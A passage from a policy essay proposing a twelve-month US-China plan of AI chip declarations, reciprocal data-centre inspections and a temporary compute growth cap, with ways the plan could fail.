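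The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little that a rival could check. Bessent described an understanding on military decisions. KJZZ reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", without indicating that the plan would cover AI. As of 21 November, neither government had reported any limit on AI development.

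The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the American hosts had cut back the agenda and were treating the summit partly as a backdrop for that meeting. Tariffs may take up much of the time, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and non-binding, and notes that they have no means of verification or enforcement. A state racing for an advantage would also want an incident channel, because an accident or a misunderstanding could hurt it too. Schaefer suspects that even with the channel, Beijing would withhold information after a serious incident, as it did early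 in the COVID-19 pandemic. But the two governments could use the same contacts to exchange declarations, announce planned steps and settle disputes about inspections.

### A twelve-month example

In this illustrative plan, the United States would move first. Trump would announce all four steps in Miami and promise no new chip restrictions while the plan ran.

| Step | What China should see | Answer due | Trigger for withdrawal |
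|---|---|---|---|
| **Declaration, 1 February 2027.** Washington publishes its chips by model, power capacity, building schedule and government share, by region | Totals that fit China's own satellite and supply estimates | 1 April: a Chinese declaration in the same units | No declaration by 15 April: Washington stops its updates and admits no inspectors |
| **Reciprocal check, 15 April to 30 June.** Washington opens 20 sites that China chooses | The declared chips, in place and working | 15 May: China opens 20 sites that Washington chooses | A refused visit, or a false entry that China cannot explain within 30 days |
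| **Temporary growth cap, 1 July to 31 December.** American compute grows at no more than a 1.5-fold annual rate | Few new installations, no stockpiles, and no finished halls waiting for chips | 1 August: China limits its growth to a twofold annual rate | No Chinese limit by 1 September, growth above it, or a large undeclared site |
| **Review, January 2028.** Both sides publish new totals and list unresolved disputes | Figures that match deliveries and inspection records | 31 January: renew, change or end the cap | Either side declines, and the cap stays lapsed |

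In the earlier example of 100 declared sites with five false entries, visiting 20 at random would give about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false entry. That is enough for a first check, but not for a permanent treaty.

The cap would be a real but limited sacrifice. American compute would grow from about 12 million H100-equivalents to 14.7 million in six months, instead of to 19 million at the recent growth rate. If China kept to its limit, the American lead would shrink from 7:1 to about 6:1. If China ignored the limit and its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the lead would still be about 5.4:1 in December, and Washington could have withdrawn in September.

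As with any one-sided cap, Washington would have to license more chips if export controls kept Chinese growth below the American rate. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few of the H200s it could buy under licence, so Washington might need to offer better chips. The plan would go no further than inspections unless Congress passed the cap by July.

### How the plan could fail

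A racing state might mimic restraint by accepting every step while keeping a hidden cluster, or by accepting six months of slower growth because it expected to win through better algorithms. Its declarations would look normal, but a rival could look for models that improved faster than the declared research could explain, leading researchers who disappeared from public view, or purchases of networking equipment that no declared site needed. A rival that saw several of these signs should ask for a special inspection before the review.

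A change of leader is less likely to catch anyone by surprise. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance depends on both men staying in power, and the Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its five-yearly congress in autumn 2027, midway through the cap. The first signs of trouble would probably be new negotiators, late data or cancelled visits. A law and a fixed inspection timetable would make such changes easier to spot, even if they could not prevent them.

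Domestic backlash could come from Congress, where many members want tighter chip controls, or from companies holding chips they could not install. Signs of it would include requests for exemptions, lawsuits and attempts to attach new restrictions on China to the bill for the cap. Some voters may support a cap, since voters from both parties opposed unchecked data-centre growth in the 2026 midterm elections, according to KJZZ. But a cap presented to them as a way to save electricity would be a weaker signal of restraint, like a data-centre moratorium.

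China might praise the American steps but not reciprocate, publishing nothing and continuing to build. Missed deadlines would show this quickly, but silence could also come from distrust or slow decision-making. Bush took five months to respond publicly to Gorbachev's troop cuts, though he was not trying to exploit them. Washington could allow one short extension if China had begun a step that Washington could check, such as naming the sites China would open. Otherwise, Washington should let the cap lapse on the announced date, leave its first declaration public, and keep the offer open.
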